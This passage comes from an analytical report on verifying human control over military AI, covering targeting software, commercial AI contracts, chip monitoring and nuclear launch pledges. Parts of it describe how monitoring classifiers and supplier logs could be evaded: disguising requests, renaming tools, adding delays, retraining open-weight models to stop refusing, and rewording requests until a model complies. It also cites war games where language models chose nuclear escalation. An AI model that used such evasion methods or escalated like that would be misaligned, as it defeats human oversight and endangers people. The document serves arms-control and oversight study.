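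The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one, and that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met legal requirements and military directives.

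The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, since a program that cross-references data and produces a score could be called a database or an AI system. They also disagree about how analysts reviewed names, which is a factual question that logs could mostly settle. The military's account would be much more credible if logs showed that analysts usually opened several other intelligence files before approving a name, and the officers' account would be if analysts usually played one recording for 20 seconds. Neither side has published such logs. The six anonymous officers had direct experience but may not be representative of a large organisation, and the military's directives don't show what analysts actually did.

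An inspector would need different logs in the two cases. Lavender reportedly generated a new score for a person from patterns in his behaviour, so a reviewer would have had to examine the reasons for the score. In Minab, Maven reportedly reused an old classification of a building, and a reviewer could have found the error with just a recent photograph.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Psychologists have measured automation bias, the excessive reliance on a machine's advice, since the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time,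 even though their instruments contradicted it. If some of Central Command's staff did expect Maven to warn them about old data, they made the first kind of error, missing a problem because the aid didn't report it.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using advice that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

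| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group of radiologists was wrong on more than half of the scans that came with wrong advice. The radiologists had to choose among several categories, and would have made some of these errors without any advice.

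*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested something closer to a targeting decision. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which they had seen, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to a military headquarters.

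People don't always defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. The over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training could help, so an inspector might reasonably ask how much training the reviewers had received.

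Approval of a wrong target gives an inspector only weak evidence that review was perfunctory. If careful reviewers accept half of all wrong proposals and perfunctory reviewers accept all of them, one wrong approval has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of perfunctory review. For an inspector who began with even odds, the Minab strike alone would raise the probability of perfunctory review to only 67%. Ten wrong approvals in a row would raise the ratio to about 1,000, unless the ten sites shared one error, such as the same outdated label in the database.

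### AI and civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and The Intercept looked for an effect of AI across many strikes instead of examining how people had chosen one target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) links an increase in civilian harm in Somalia to the arrival of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson's book on the programme reports that the US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

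The Intercept's version of Shabibi (2026) is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but the article makes a more cautious claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The cautious claim is easier to defend. An increase in civilian deaths after December 2017 counts against promises that AI would protect civilians, but the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose considerably over the next two years. More strikes could have killed more civilians even without AI.

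Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes would remove part of this problem, but it would not show which strikes involved AI, and the US military keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret. Suppose that four of 40 strikes harmed civilians before the military began using Maven, and 18 of 120 did afterwards. The share of harmful strikes would have risen from 10% to 15%. If Maven contributed to 30 of the later strikes, those 30 could include all 18 harmful ones, a rate of 60%, or none of them. The totals therefore can't show whether Maven made strikes more or less likely to harm civilians.

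To narrow this range, outsiders would need to know which strikes used Maven and what it had detected in each. They would also need to know whether an analyst had already seen the same person or vehicle, because software that confirms a human's observation has less influence than software that starts the process. Even with a complete list of strikes, it would be hard to compare those that used Maven with those that didn't, since commanders may have used it mostly for the hardest cases.

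Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

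This strike looks suspicious by the first of the five records, because software drew attention to the target and the attack might not have happened without it. But Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and as far as the public account shows, people judged that vehicle to be a threat. They may have done so carefully or in a few seconds, and the drone video and the commander's radio messages would help an inspector find out which. Nobody outside the military could have known to ask for Maven's records as well, because its role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

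## Commercial AI models in military use

A state under suspicion usually controls its own targeting records. But when its armed forces use a private company's AI model, the company may hold a second set of records outside the chain of command. Two American cases from 2026 give some idea of what those records could contain. Anthropic sued the Defense Department after a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude, and OpenAI published parts of its own agreement with the department.

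### The two limits Anthropic kept

The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests largely on uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

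Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. The company had also offered to help the Department of War make such systems more reliable, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. Unlike a treaty ban, Anthropic's limit might therefore have lapsed once the models improved.

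| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reaches its agreement |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal designation |
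| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the department |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts applied different laws. The California judge found that the department had misused a procurement law aimed at sabotage and had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court considered a separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain law and found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

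Even a final court victory might not restore Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, because the department is free to choose its suppliers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September and expected to move the rest that month.

### What Anthropic could see

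Anthropic had no technical way to check whether the department respected the two limits. On classified systems, once the company had handed the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. The California court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. An inspector would have to ask the department for the scores, and would want the department to have deposited hashes of them beforehand, as with sealed attack records. Evidence of Claude's part in the Minab strike would also have to come from the department or its contractors, because Anthropic's logs are unlikely to show what Claude proposed.

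This also limits the value of Anthropic's assurances. The company wrote in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Without access to the requests, it presumably based this on what its customers and partners had told it. One of the department's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The public record does not show what the executive wanted to know, but asking a vendor was probably one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how Claude had been used.

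Anthropic can also train a model to refuse some tasks, and the refusals work without any connection to the company. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Refusals could be useful evidence if the customer logged them. An inspector might find, for example, that Claude refused to assign a drone to a target and that somebody then reworded the request until Claude complied.

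### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says it kept more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, in data centres the customer reaches over a network. OpenAI runs the safety checks, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

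The published contract language is narrower than that limit. It allows "all lawful purposes" and says the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If nothing requires human control, the clause does not forbid the model from directing these weapons independently. The department's directive on autonomy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause probably permits some attacks that would be illicit under a total ban.

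OpenAI says later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. However, the published text cites the directive by its January 2023 date only in a sentence about testing, not in the sentence about human control. This could matter because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point.

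The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises this as a demand for no "kill switches". A classifier that blocked requests during an operation would seem to conflict with this requirement, but one that only recorded them would not. Suppliers may therefore be able to observe a violation but not stop it. Their observations would still be useful for verification, although a company that has watched the government blacklist a competitor may be reluctant to report a violation.

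### Signals in a supplier's logs

A program might watch a valley through drone cameras and send a picture to a cloud model every ten seconds, asking which vehicles are military. Each request includes a list of "tools", which are functions the program can run for the model, such as taking a closer picture or assigning a drone to a vehicle. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to run it, and the program runs the tool and reports the result to the model. If the model's supplier keeps full logs, it can see all of these exchanges.

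| Signal | What would suggest AI control | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | The program asks which vehicle to attack | An officer reviews every answer |
| Classifier scores | Many requests score high for weapons use | The customer is running a war game |
| Rate and timing | Requests arrive every ten seconds, day and night | The program only alerts people |
| List of tools | One tool assigns a drone to a target | The tool only puts a proposal on a screen |
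| Delay before a result | The tool reports success within half a second | It confirms receipt, and a person decides later |

The content of requests to a commercial model is the easiest signal to disguise. A request to locate the largest tracked vehicle in a picture looks like ordinary image labelling, but other software can turn the answer into a target. The requests may also be the same whether or not a person is involved. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that a loitering munition may shift between attacks authorised by a person and attacks carried out by AI, depending on the mission.

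A classifier is a program, often a smaller neural network, that scores requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. Suppliers need classifiers because people can't read millions of requests. But a classifier that works well on requests from the general public may be nearly useless on a military account. Suppose 90% of requests from an autonomous weapon mention attacking something, compared with 0.1% of requests from civilian customers. A request from the weapon is then 900 times as likely to mention an attack as one from a civilian. If human-supervised targeting staff mention attacks in 60% of their requests, a request from the weapon is only 1.5 times as likely to mention one as a request from the staff.

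Timing is more informative because it can show that no person had time to decide. If a tool reports hundreds of times that a drone has begun its attack 0.4 seconds after the model's answer, nobody can have been approving the attacks one by one. A violator could add a random delay, as with a drone's reaction time, but it would be harder to imitate a human staff's other habits, such as slowing down at night, changing shifts and rejecting some proposals.

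Verifiers most need to know what the customer's software does with a model's answer, but the supplier's logs contain only the customer's description of it. A tool called "assign_drone" might launch an attack or add a line to an officer's list, and a violator could name an attack tool "update_record", so someone has to examine the program itself. OpenAI's cleared engineers might get to see it, but secrecy laws would normally prevent them from telling a treaty body. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work for checking many kinds of claims about AI, so a treaty that protected such engineers might achieve more than one that demanded better classifiers.

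### Can a cloud model control a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only service could not power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need "edge deployment", in which the model runs on the weapon or on another device in the field. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a post on X by OpenAI's national security chief, who wrote that cloud access ensures the models "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware".

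The argument is right about a drone that has lost its link, because the drone cannot reach a distant model. Even with a link, a cloud model would be poor at piloting a drone because of the delay. If a picture took one second to reach the data centre by satellite, the model took three seconds to answer, and the order took another second to return, a truck travelling at 15 metres a second would have moved 75 metres.

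However, the model only has to choose the truck, and a small tracking network on the drone, perhaps from another company, can then follow it. If the program monitoring the valley launched the attack without human approval, the drone, the program and the distant model would together form an autonomous weapon. The argument depends heavily on the word "directly", because the customer's own software can connect the model to the weapon. The UN elements' wording about components "operating together" would probably cover this arrangement.

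The weapon may not need a link during the attack. A cloud model could pick 500 targets from satellite images overnight, and a script could load the coordinates onto 500 drones before take-off. The drones would carry no AI and could fly in radio silence, yet no person would have selected any targets. The owner could object that the drones selected nothing, so a rule would have to cover the whole chain from the image to the attack.

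OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the agreement. It relies on its contract, safety checks and staff, as well as on supplying the models only through the cloud. The contract, safety checks and staff have to provide most of the protection. Cloud-only supply helps mainly by keeping requests where the supplier can log them.

### When the supplier sees nothing

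| How the customer gets the model | What the supplier can observe | What can still restrain the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial cloud | Requests, answers, timing and tools | The supplier can block requests or close the account |
| Classified cloud with the supplier's own checks, as OpenAI describes | Whatever its checks and cleared staff can report | The contract, and blocking if the government allows it |
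| Copy on a classified network, as with Claude Gov | Almost nothing beyond what the customer passes on | The contract and trained refusals |
| Open-weight model | Nothing | The licence and trained refusals |

A supplier can keep some oversight of its model in a classified environment, where OpenAI says it runs its own checks. Who operates the model matters more than whether its use is classified. A customer with its own copy can run it without any outside log, and if the customer also has access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, it can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Defense Department is already introducing frontier models tuned for military use. Such tuning can have ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model military vocabulary, but an outsider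 could not tell whether it had also trained the model to stop refusing certain requests.

The systems listed in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* include Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from researchers linked to China's army. Both build on Llama, a family of models from Meta that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use when the Chinese researchers adapted its model, but Meta had no technical way to stop them or to see what they did with it. A state planning a violation would have good reason to choose an open-weight model, even a somewhat weaker one, so checking suppliers' logs would mostly catch careless violators.

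### What inspectors could learn from AI chips

Large models still need chips, whoever supplies the software. Scher and Thiergart examine how states could monitor those chips under an international agreement, assuming that a well-resourced government might try to cheat. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Alternatively, they could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers at known locations. If a reply reaches the server within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

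Inspectors would then try to establish what the chips were doing. The methods Scher and Thiergart discuss are mainly for detecting large training runs, in which a company or state creates a new model, and are less suitable for detecting the use of a finished model to control weapons.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Limitation for weapons control |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power use | Perhaps whether chips are training a model or running one | Targeting and office work may look alike |
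| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | The limit deliberately lets models go on answering text requests |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether the owner described that work truthfully | The sample could reveal secret targets |
| Checking chip memory with a secure processor | Whether a chip is running the declared program | The program may be lawful, and its answers misused elsewhere |

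Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's owner proves what most of its chips were doing to show that too little chip time was left for a violation. This makes sense for training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, but controlling weapons takes very little computing. If one attack takes 20 requests, each occupying eight chips for two seconds, it uses 320 chip-seconds. A thousand such attacks would use about 0.04% of what a data centre with 10,000 chips can provide in a day. The owner could account for 99.9% of the chips' time in a day and still have enough left for 2,500 attacks.

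Even if inspectors knew exactly what the chips computed, they would not know how the answers were used. A model might produce the words "vehicle 14, tank" for an analyst writing a report, an officer considering a strike or a program that launches drones, and the chips would do the same calculation each time. To distinguish these cases, inspectors would have to trace the connections out of the data centre, much as they would trace the wires inside a drone, and look for any route to a weapon that did not pass through a person. A data centre has far more connections than a drone, and its owner can change many of them in software.

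Chip monitoring could still support a promise to supply a model only through the cloud. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. If this worked, inspectors would know that no weapon carried that model. But a weapon could carry a different one, and a small recognition network like the V2U's would run on a chip with far less computing power than a data centre.

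Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. They expect that location reports from the chips themselves will need better protection against tampering, and that it would probably be difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing from their power use when a state is trying to cheat. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research. They consider many AI agreements likely to be verifiable even in the near term, but they assume strong political commitment and some cooperation from the states under inspection. Those assumptions seem weakest at military data centres, where the same chips may process intelligence, plan operations and run cyber attacks. A state might let inspectors count the chips at such a site long before it let them see any of the work the chips do.

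States could also design AI systems to refuse requests that violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Refusal would work best against explicit requests to run an attack without human approval. If a model receives only a picture and a question about tracked vehicles, its input doesn't show whether an officer or a drone will act on the answer.

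## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

Nuclear launch is the only use of force that most nuclear-armed states have already promised to keep under human control. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

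The American readout does not define human control or provide for inspection. Checking an attack afterwards, the most promising approach for drones, would also be useless here, because proof that a computer had started a nuclear war would come too late. Outsiders would have to establish in advance that the system cannot launch without a person. This capability check would apply to some of the most secret equipment a state owns.

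### Who has promised what

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. India said in February 2026 that such decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role, apparently its first such statement, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*.

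The United States has maintained its pledge under a new president. The Trump administration told the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but a person can be involved without being in control, and Bessent did not define "major". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

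Support for wider declarations has weakened. The United States signed a 2024 declaration on military AI in Seoul that included the nuclear pledge, while China declined. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Hiebert.

In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle. The United States and China have since agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which could take up the question. But governments have still made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

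### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best known. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, and officers judge whether the warning is real. The president then talks to advisers, chooses a response and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a short coded message. Missile crews check the message against codes in a safe, and at least two officers must then turn their keys together. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

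AI could lawfully filter out false alarms, predict where missiles will land, summarise the president's options or find a working communications route. Letting AI authorise a launch, for instance because the president had not answered in time, would clearly break the pledge. Whether the pledge allows uses between these cases depends on its wording.

| Use of AI | US–China wording, 2024 | US–British–French wording, 2022 |
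|---|---|---|
| Summarises the options for the president | Allowed | Allowed if people remain involved |
| Judges alone whether a warning is real | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
| Sends the order and fires the missiles after the president decides | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
| Orders a launch because nobody can reach the president | Breach | Breach |

The second row matters because a person at that step may once have prevented a disaster. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so replacing him with software would arguably have left "the decision to use nuclear weapons" to humans.

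AI analysis is likely to move closer to nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a Pentagon strategy to use AI to interpret information from every branch of the armed forces. One of the strategy's five priorities is integrating nuclear command and communications. The paper also cites war games in which language models played national leaders. Most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A president could lawfully receive advice from such a model, and people under time pressure often rely too much on machines.

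### What a state could show to outsiders

A state might invite foreign visitors to a training copy of a launch centre, where they could see two key switches too far apart for one person to turn both. It could also show them duty rosters with the names removed. This would be good evidence that the procedure calls for two people, but it would not rule out a computer sending the same electrical signal as the keys. A rule for crews also does not restrict the leader who orders a launch, and an American president needs nobody's agreement to give that order.

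A device that requires a human-held code gives stronger evidence, because it can physically block the weapon. Many American weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until somebody enters the right code. The owner could demonstrate the lock on a dummy warhead by entering several wrong codes and then the right one. Visitors would learn that the lock works, but not who or what holds the code, and a computer that stores a copy can open the lock by itself.

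Codes can also become a formality. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the American air force had for years kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros. The air force denied it. Even American experts could not settle the question from public evidence, so a foreign visitor would have little chance of doing so.

Observers at an exercise could ask one officer to withhold a key and see whether the simulated launch stops. If it does, the system needs that officer in the mode they tested. The system might also have a wartime mode that can launch without the officer, and sealed records of the exercise would not reveal that mode.

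Published doctrine is the weakest evidence that humans control nuclear launch, though it also reveals the fewest secrets. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. But a state that had automated its launch system could publish the same sentence, so the sentence provides almost no evidence of human control. Doctrine may still be useful inside the government, because an engineer ordered to automate the decision can cite it when objecting. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could share their assessments of specific threatening systems, including AI. This would at least tell each side which systems worry the other.

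Each of the four kinds of evidence can show that people have a place in the procedure but cannot rule out another way to launch.

### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built such an alternative, and outsiders still disagree about how automatic it was. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. Commanders could switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested its contact with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, rockets could fly across the country and broadcast a launch order to the surviving missiles.

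Accounts differ on who or what would launch the special rockets. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, said a few duty officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. In a 1992 interview with an American researcher, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, described an automatic system triggered by sensors. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had designed a fully automatic version but that the military leadership had rejected it.

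Yarynich's account is the most detailed, and most Western historians seem to prefer it. But all three men were insiders who spoke after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when such things were unusually easy to discuss. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Its current degree of automation isn't public.

In a 1984 test, one of the special rockets transmitted an order that launched an intercontinental missile. Satellites and other foreign sensors could have tracked both flights, but they could not have shown whether a person had ordered the first. An inspector in the bunker might have met the duty officers, but would also have had to trace the wiring to check that the launch system's own sensors could not bypass the officers.

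Even complete access to Perimeter might not show whether it complied with the current pledge. If leaders switch on an automatic system in a crisis and it launches an hour later, they could claim to have made the decision when they switched it on. A commander who set a drone's search area hours before it attacked could make a similar argument. States would need to agree on whether human control requires a decision about each attack or permits a standing instruction.

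### Aircraft with visible differences

Arms controllers have dealt before with restricted weapons that looked like permitted equipment. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited missile launchers and heavy bombers. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They checked compliance mainly by satellite.

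A bomber and a tanker that refuels other aircraft may have the same airframe. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers of a type that otherwise counted as heavy bombers. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), it agreed to give them "functionally related observable differences" showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job. The differences had to be visible to the other side's satellites and connected to what the aircraft could do, so a permanently closed bomb bay might have been enough, but painting "tanker" on the wings would not have been.

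The treaty sometimes required less. Any externally observable difference was enough to distinguish existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. The American air force added distinctive curved panels where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage. These panels served as labels, since a B-52 without them could still have carried the missiles. The two countries also simply agreed that the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to a Soviet bomber, would not count as a heavy bomber in its existing configuration.

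Cruise missiles were harder to verify and are a closer precedent for software. The preface to Huisken's monograph on SALT II explains that a missile's appearance, test flights and carrier aircraft did not reliably reveal its range or type of warhead. The negotiators therefore agreed that if one missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type would count as long-range. Shorter-range types had to look different from long-range ones, and unarmed pilotless aircraft had to look different from cruise missiles.

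A similar rule could treat every launch-control system of a given type as automated if one of them had ever completed a test without a human order. Such a test would be hard to observe because a launch program can run in a closed room with the missiles disconnected, whereas a missile has to fly 600 kilometres through open air, where foreign sensors may track it.

### Counting warheads by their neutrons

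The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, relied on a measurement rather than a visible difference to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to use some former SS-20 bases for SS-25s, which were carried on trucks in sealed canisters. American negotiators worried that a canister might hide an SS-20.

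The SS-25 was slightly larger than the other missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, although *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls the two externally identical. The problem was that inspectors could not see into the canister.

The solution relied on neutrons, which the warheads emit and which pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In summer 1989, an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Later teams compared each canister's reading with this benchmark. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the Soviet side to open, whatever the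 readings.

A threshold as loose as 50% can work when the difference is large. Suppose one warhead gives a reading of 100. A reading between 50 and 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give about 300. The instrument therefore did not need to be very precise or to reveal how the warhead was built. The random opening was a further check in case somebody fooled the detector. For the first three years, each country could make 20 inspections a year at short notice, and each used all 60.

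Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* describes a simpler use of neutrons under a later treaty, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Both measurements depended on a physical property of the weapon that its owner could not switch off before the inspectors arrived.

### Could lawful AI look different?

A program that issues a launch order adds no weight and emits no particles of its own, and it could be identical to one that advises a commander. If a model outputs "launch", that output is advice when it appears on a screen and authorisation when it goes straight to a transmitter.

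States could therefore build the visible difference into the connections. Suppose an AI that analyses warnings sends its results to a screen in the command centre through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. Data can travel to the screen but not back. If the machine that transmits launch orders has no data connection to the screen, and accepts orders only from a keyboard and two mechanical keys, a person has to enter any order that follows from the AI's results. An inspector could examine the fibre and keys without reading the AI's code. Like sealing a bomb bay, this separation limits what the system can do, because the AI cannot send an order by that route.

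Separating subsystems may be easier in a nuclear command centre than in a drone, because a command centre has room for extra equipment and can tolerate a few seconds' delay. But satellite images cannot show the wiring in a bunker, and a map of the cables would help an enemy attack them. Inspectors would also have to rule out a hidden second connection. States might first reveal the design in a training centre, although visitors would not know whether the real system matched it.

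Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the strongest case for borrowing from nuclear arms control. It compares systems for checking that states do not acquire nuclear weapons, that Washington and Moscow respect limits on theirs, and that nobody tests them. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier systems did worse. Inspectors checking that states were not acquiring nuclear weapons had concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the inspection system.

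Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as those in nuclear arms control. He wants engineers to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and states to start with an incomplete system that they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles.

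*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, published in June 2026, is much less optimistic, because AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. The paper adds that AI is digital, develops quickly and comes largely from private companies, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. It suggests that formal arms control for AI may be premature and states could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

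The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Baker is mainly concerned with training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count much as they count missiles. But a launch decision needs so little computing that Soviet engineers could design an automatic trigger with the computers of the early 1980s. A state could declare every AI chip it owned and still have an automatic launch system, so the 2026 paper's objection seems stronger for this pledge. Baker's advice to start small still applies and is close to the paper's own suggestion. States could first agree on what human control means, then describe their procedures to each other, and only later discuss letting anyone inspect the equipment.

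### After New START

States rarely accept inspections, even for weapons that are easy to count. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires rivals who trust each other to some extent and who both feel highly vulnerable.

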